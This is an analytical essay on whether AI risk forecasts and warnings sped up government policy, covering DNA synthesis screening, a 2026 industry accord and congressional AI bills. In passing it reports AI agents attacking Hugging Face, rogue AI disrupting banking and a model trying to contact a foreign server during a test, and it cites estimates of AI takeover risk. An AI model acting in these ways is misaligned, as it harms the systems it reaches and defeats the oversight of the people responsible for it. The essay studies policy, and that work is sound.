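On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He saw a "substantial risk" that systems would fill in all the missing steps in two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He based this on six months of work with biosecurity experts. He described that work only in outline and offered senators a private briefing on the details.

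In his extrapolation, Amodei assumed that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of three quantities. The number of chips in a training run was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply power by 5.7 to 20 each year, or by 32 to 8,000 over two to three years. Amodei did not explain how much of this growth would turn unreliable help with a laboratory step into reliable help, so the arithmetic is better evidence for rapid progress than for a particular date.

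Senators of both parties were alarmed by the risk that AI could be used to make bioweapons, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI 97 days after the hearing. Among other things, the order required the White House science office to write rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which a skilled person could assemble into a dangerous virus. The office published the rules in April 2024 in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) and presented them as a way to manage the risks of AI. Under the rules, federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders.

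The order does not cite Amodei, and its timing is more simply explained by work already under way. Four days before the hearing, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies and said it was already drafting an executive order. Amodei acknowledged that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March. Federal guidance on screening DNA orders dated from 2010, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

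Amodei had not asked for DNA screening in his written testimony either. He wanted a secure supply chain for chips and models, mandatory safety tests before release, and funding for research on testing. Biden's order made the largest developers report their test results but did not require their models to pass. Amodei's forecast probably strengthened a case that other people had already made.

The government then lost much of the time it had gained. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The screening rules were due to apply to researchers from late April, but on 5 May Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace them (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline, and will take full effect in October 2027 (NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone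 else?*). Amodei had warned about the period from July 2025 to July 2026. The 2024 rules would have been in place just before that period began, but the new ones will not take full effect until more than a year after it ended.

The new policy is stricter. Suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through screening software that a federal standards agency has verified. DNA printers in laboratories must refuse jobs that the software has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, and NTI wants Congress to extend it to all suppliers. American experts quoted in the science news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that the standards agency would get enough money to enforce it.

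DNA screening survived a change of president because its supporters had reasons for it that did not depend on AI. Trump's 2025 order dealt with the safety of biological research in general. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to agreement on national security, support from industry and biosecurity incidents. The signatories of a June 2026 open letter calling for compulsory screening ranged from the heads of major AI companies to AI sceptics (GEN, 2026). Screening is a low-regret measure because a government that rejects Amodei's forecast can still want it.

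The evidence on whether the forecast was accurate is mixed. Anthropic began treating models as possibly dangerous in biology 22 months after the testimony, and OpenAI did so after 24 months, both only as a precaution. In Active Site's 2025 trial, described earlier, language models did not significantly help novices complete the core laboratory work. Novices with the models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

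SecureBio and RAND studied the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. The novices' lack of practical skill was therefore probably not their only problem, and the models of mid-2025 had not filled in all the missing steps for a beginner. The trial does not show whether the models of 2026 did, and it took place a year before the end of the period that Amodei's forecast covered.

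### Officials who cited forecasts

Some leaders have openly cited AI forecasts or warnings. In October 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the government's AI Safety Institute in a speech that quoted a statement in which hundreds of AI experts urged the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The speech meets the first half of the test, although the statement gave no date or probability. However, the institute grew out of an AI taskforce for which Sunak's government had promised £100 million in April, a month before the statement came out.

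In 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab without waiting for a biological attack. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both warned about the risk, have promised up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The spending probably reflects some forecast of what AI will be able to do, but it can't be attributed to any single publication.

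In May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that it now expected this "already next year". She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget. When campaigners asked for her evidence, the Commission pointed to statements by AI company leaders, including Amodei. Six months after the speech, despite the forecast, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

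Vice President JD Vance reportedly said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, he reportedly replied that he did not know, because China might not pause. He may well have believed the scenario without drawing the intended lesson, because a reader who thinks China will race anyway can take a warning about a race as a reason to hurry.

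American policy over the following months put speed first. The administration's action plan of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, called for fewer regulations and faster construction of data centres. It also included testing advanced models for national security risks and screening DNA orders. Readers worried by *AI 2027* would want such measures, but no public evidence connects them to the scenario. Vance's reading of it shows that a detailed scenario can reach the top of a government within weeks, which few technical papers do, but it is not evidence that the government acted earlier.

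### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Amodei published an essay on AI policy, and in July employees of AI companies asked governments in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to help pace AI development. Congress did little at first. In early September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the Senate was away until the 14th, although Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

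The mood changed within a week. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and he and other insiders warned that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

Seventeen days later, Amodei and the heads of five other companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They promised stronger internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. The short interval makes this the best case for the timing half of the test. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, so the accord might have followed without Amodei's call. It also left out his main request, which was to slow AI development. Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape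 human control and says nobody can slow its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

The table lists the main federal steps that followed, with the reasons officials gave or the earlier decisions behind them.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason or origin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | Keeping America ahead in AI |
| 5 November | White House issues the DNA screening policy | Trump's order of May 2025 |
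| 5 November | Justice Department announces an AI task force | A memorandum of 13 October on misuse of AI |
| 18 November | Two senators ask the White House for stronger cyber defences | Recent incidents |
| 3 December | White House and companies set dates for auditors and controls | The September accord |

METR also published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. The two federal measures of that day had earlier origins, so their timing is not evidence that the report prompted them. The Justice Department's memorandum was already more than three weeks old, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

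The Super Intelligence Force could still turn a forecast into policy. Ruberry reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, and Carter lists Vance among its members in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make the report due by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. But one of its purposes is to prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

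Officials also had a political reason to act soon. Emil Michael, the force's vice chair, said the day before METR's report that the force would publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies. He wanted to reassure the public, because otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that "could kill the industry" (Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). A forecast can therefore lead a government to act sooner by making its opponents more likely to act.

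At the December meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor deadline falls about three months after the accord, which is quick compared with legislation. The controls are meant to keep models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways". That description fits the attack on Hugging Face much better than it fits METR's subject, AI speeding up its own development.

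Congress has more ambitious plans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

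Democrats won both chambers in November, but according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), passing AI legislation will be difficult because legislating is slow and Trump opposes anything that could hold the industry back. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

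The argument about automated AI research, METR's subject, has at least reached the people who lobby Congress. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a special committee of both chambers, arguing that the threat from such research is urgent. If Congress sets one up and its members cite METR, that would be the clearest case so far of a published assessment leading officials to act sooner.

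### Whether forecasts or incidents create urgency

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that research on AI timelines was overrated. He and his colleagues had been confident that language and image models would improve a great deal between 2020 and 2022, and they were right, but knowing this helped them prepare very little. People still had to coordinate with other organisations, explain the problem to those who had ignored the earlier forecasts, and examine particular systems, some of whose risks nobody could have foreseen. In his view, forecasters had already done their most useful work by showing that human-level AI this century was a serious possibility.

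Brundage later withdrew this argument. He had come to think that timelines matter because officials act only when they see urgency, and a government that believes it has decades will leave the problem to its successors.

His later view is right about urgency, but much of the urgency in 2026 came from events. Wiblin thinks the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He has no survey or voting record to prove this, but the senators' letter of 18 November fits his account. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, pointed to software flaws that AI had found, rogue AI that disrupted banking, and a Chinese model that tried to contact a server in China during a test.

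Coxon's case is harder to classify because his warning was about the future. His resignation may have persuaded people who would have ignored another forecast. Giving up a job at a leading AI company shows that someone takes his own warning seriously, which publishing a probability does not.

A government that waits for incidents may also respond to the wrong ones. The senators wrote during a week of computer failures that had stopped air travel and disrupted JPMorgan Chase. AI would have been easy to blame, but the country's top homeland security official attributed the failures to ageing computer systems. A government that waits will also act too late if the first incident is the catastrophe itself.

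Forecasts may still have affected how officials understood the attack on Hugging Face. Without years of warnings about AI systems that escape control, they might have treated it as an ordinary security failure at one company. Forecasts can also give people time to write a good law before an incident makes it possible to pass one. Wiblin expects that after another shock, politicians will be far more willing to act but the debate will be angrier and less technical, so he wants experts to draft legislation now. Neither effect produces the kind of citation the test counts, so the test probably understates the influence of forecasts.

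### How publication can backfire

Rivals can learn what is possible from a forecast meant as a warning. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By the time satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, the United States was already building far more. An official who learns that superhuman AI may arrive in 2027 can respond by trying to build it before China does, as Vance's reported answer suggests. Amodei's 2023 testimony also invited this response, because he argued that giving up the technology would hand its power to America's adversaries.

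Publishing technical details carries a greater risk than publishing forecast dates. According to a statement that Chan and Huamani reprinted, Sam McCandlish feared giving Anthropic's rivals a roadmap, which he thought would also worsen the risks that worried METR. This argument is plausible for a training method but much weaker for a growth rate or a probability. A competitor could learn little from those figures about how to go faster, but an official needs them to choose a policy's starting date.

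Publishing a forecast does more good than harm if it speeds up safeguards more than it speeds up the capability. If a forecast brings a safeguard forward by six months but attracts enough investment to bring the capability forward by eight, the country has two months less to prepare. Nobody has measured either effect for AI. Companies were already investing heavily for commercial reasons, so one more forecast probably speeds up development only a little, but it may also do little to speed up a busy legislature.

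Officials can also stop listening to forecasters. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the "Doomer narratives were wrong". In some of those narratives, one company's AI would improve itself and leave every rival behind, but he saw several companies with similar models. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company does not pull away until 2027, so nothing in 2025 could have refuted that part of the scenario. But a busy official may not distinguish a forecast that has failed from one that is not yet due, particularly when a scenario has a year in its title. A wrong forecast therefore damages a forecaster's credibility most when they have published one memorable date without the range around it.

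Frequent revision can limit this damage. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, added two shorter updates that October and November because its authors thought AI was changing too fast for a yearly publication. If the time horizon doubles every four months, an official who reads an update every four months will use a figure at most one doubling old, instead of three with yearly updates. But frequent changes can look like indecision, so each update should explain whether new data or a new judgement moved the date.

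A warning may also look wrong because people heeded it. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent far less and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending replied that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Neither side could settle the matter, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs.

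Amodei's biological forecast has the same difficulty. It applied only if developers and governments failed to put safeguards in place, and Anthropic and OpenAI added some. The absence of an attack is therefore weak evidence against him. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an attack at 40 per cent without safeguards and 5 per cent with them, a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent either way, and an official finds the two equally believable. If no attack happens, the official should lower the forecaster's chance of being right from 50 to 38 per cent if there were no safeguards, but only to 49 per cent if there were.

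Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, said in a series of lectures in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years. He thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because they will not. He admits that no model or set of past cases supports a particular number. If governments slow development and humans are still in control at the end of 2029, his supporters and critics will disagree about whether the slowdown worked or the warning was a false alarm.

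Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing two probabilities, one for the case where people act on the warning and one for the case where they do not, and by naming a test that safeguards cannot affect. For a biological forecast, that test is a trial in which novices use models without their safeguards. Active Site's trial included some models without safeguards, so it is better evidence about Amodei's forecast than the absence of an attack. Researchers could repeat the trial every year with the newest models, so that a government could see when models gained the capability even if safeguards prevented anyone from using it.
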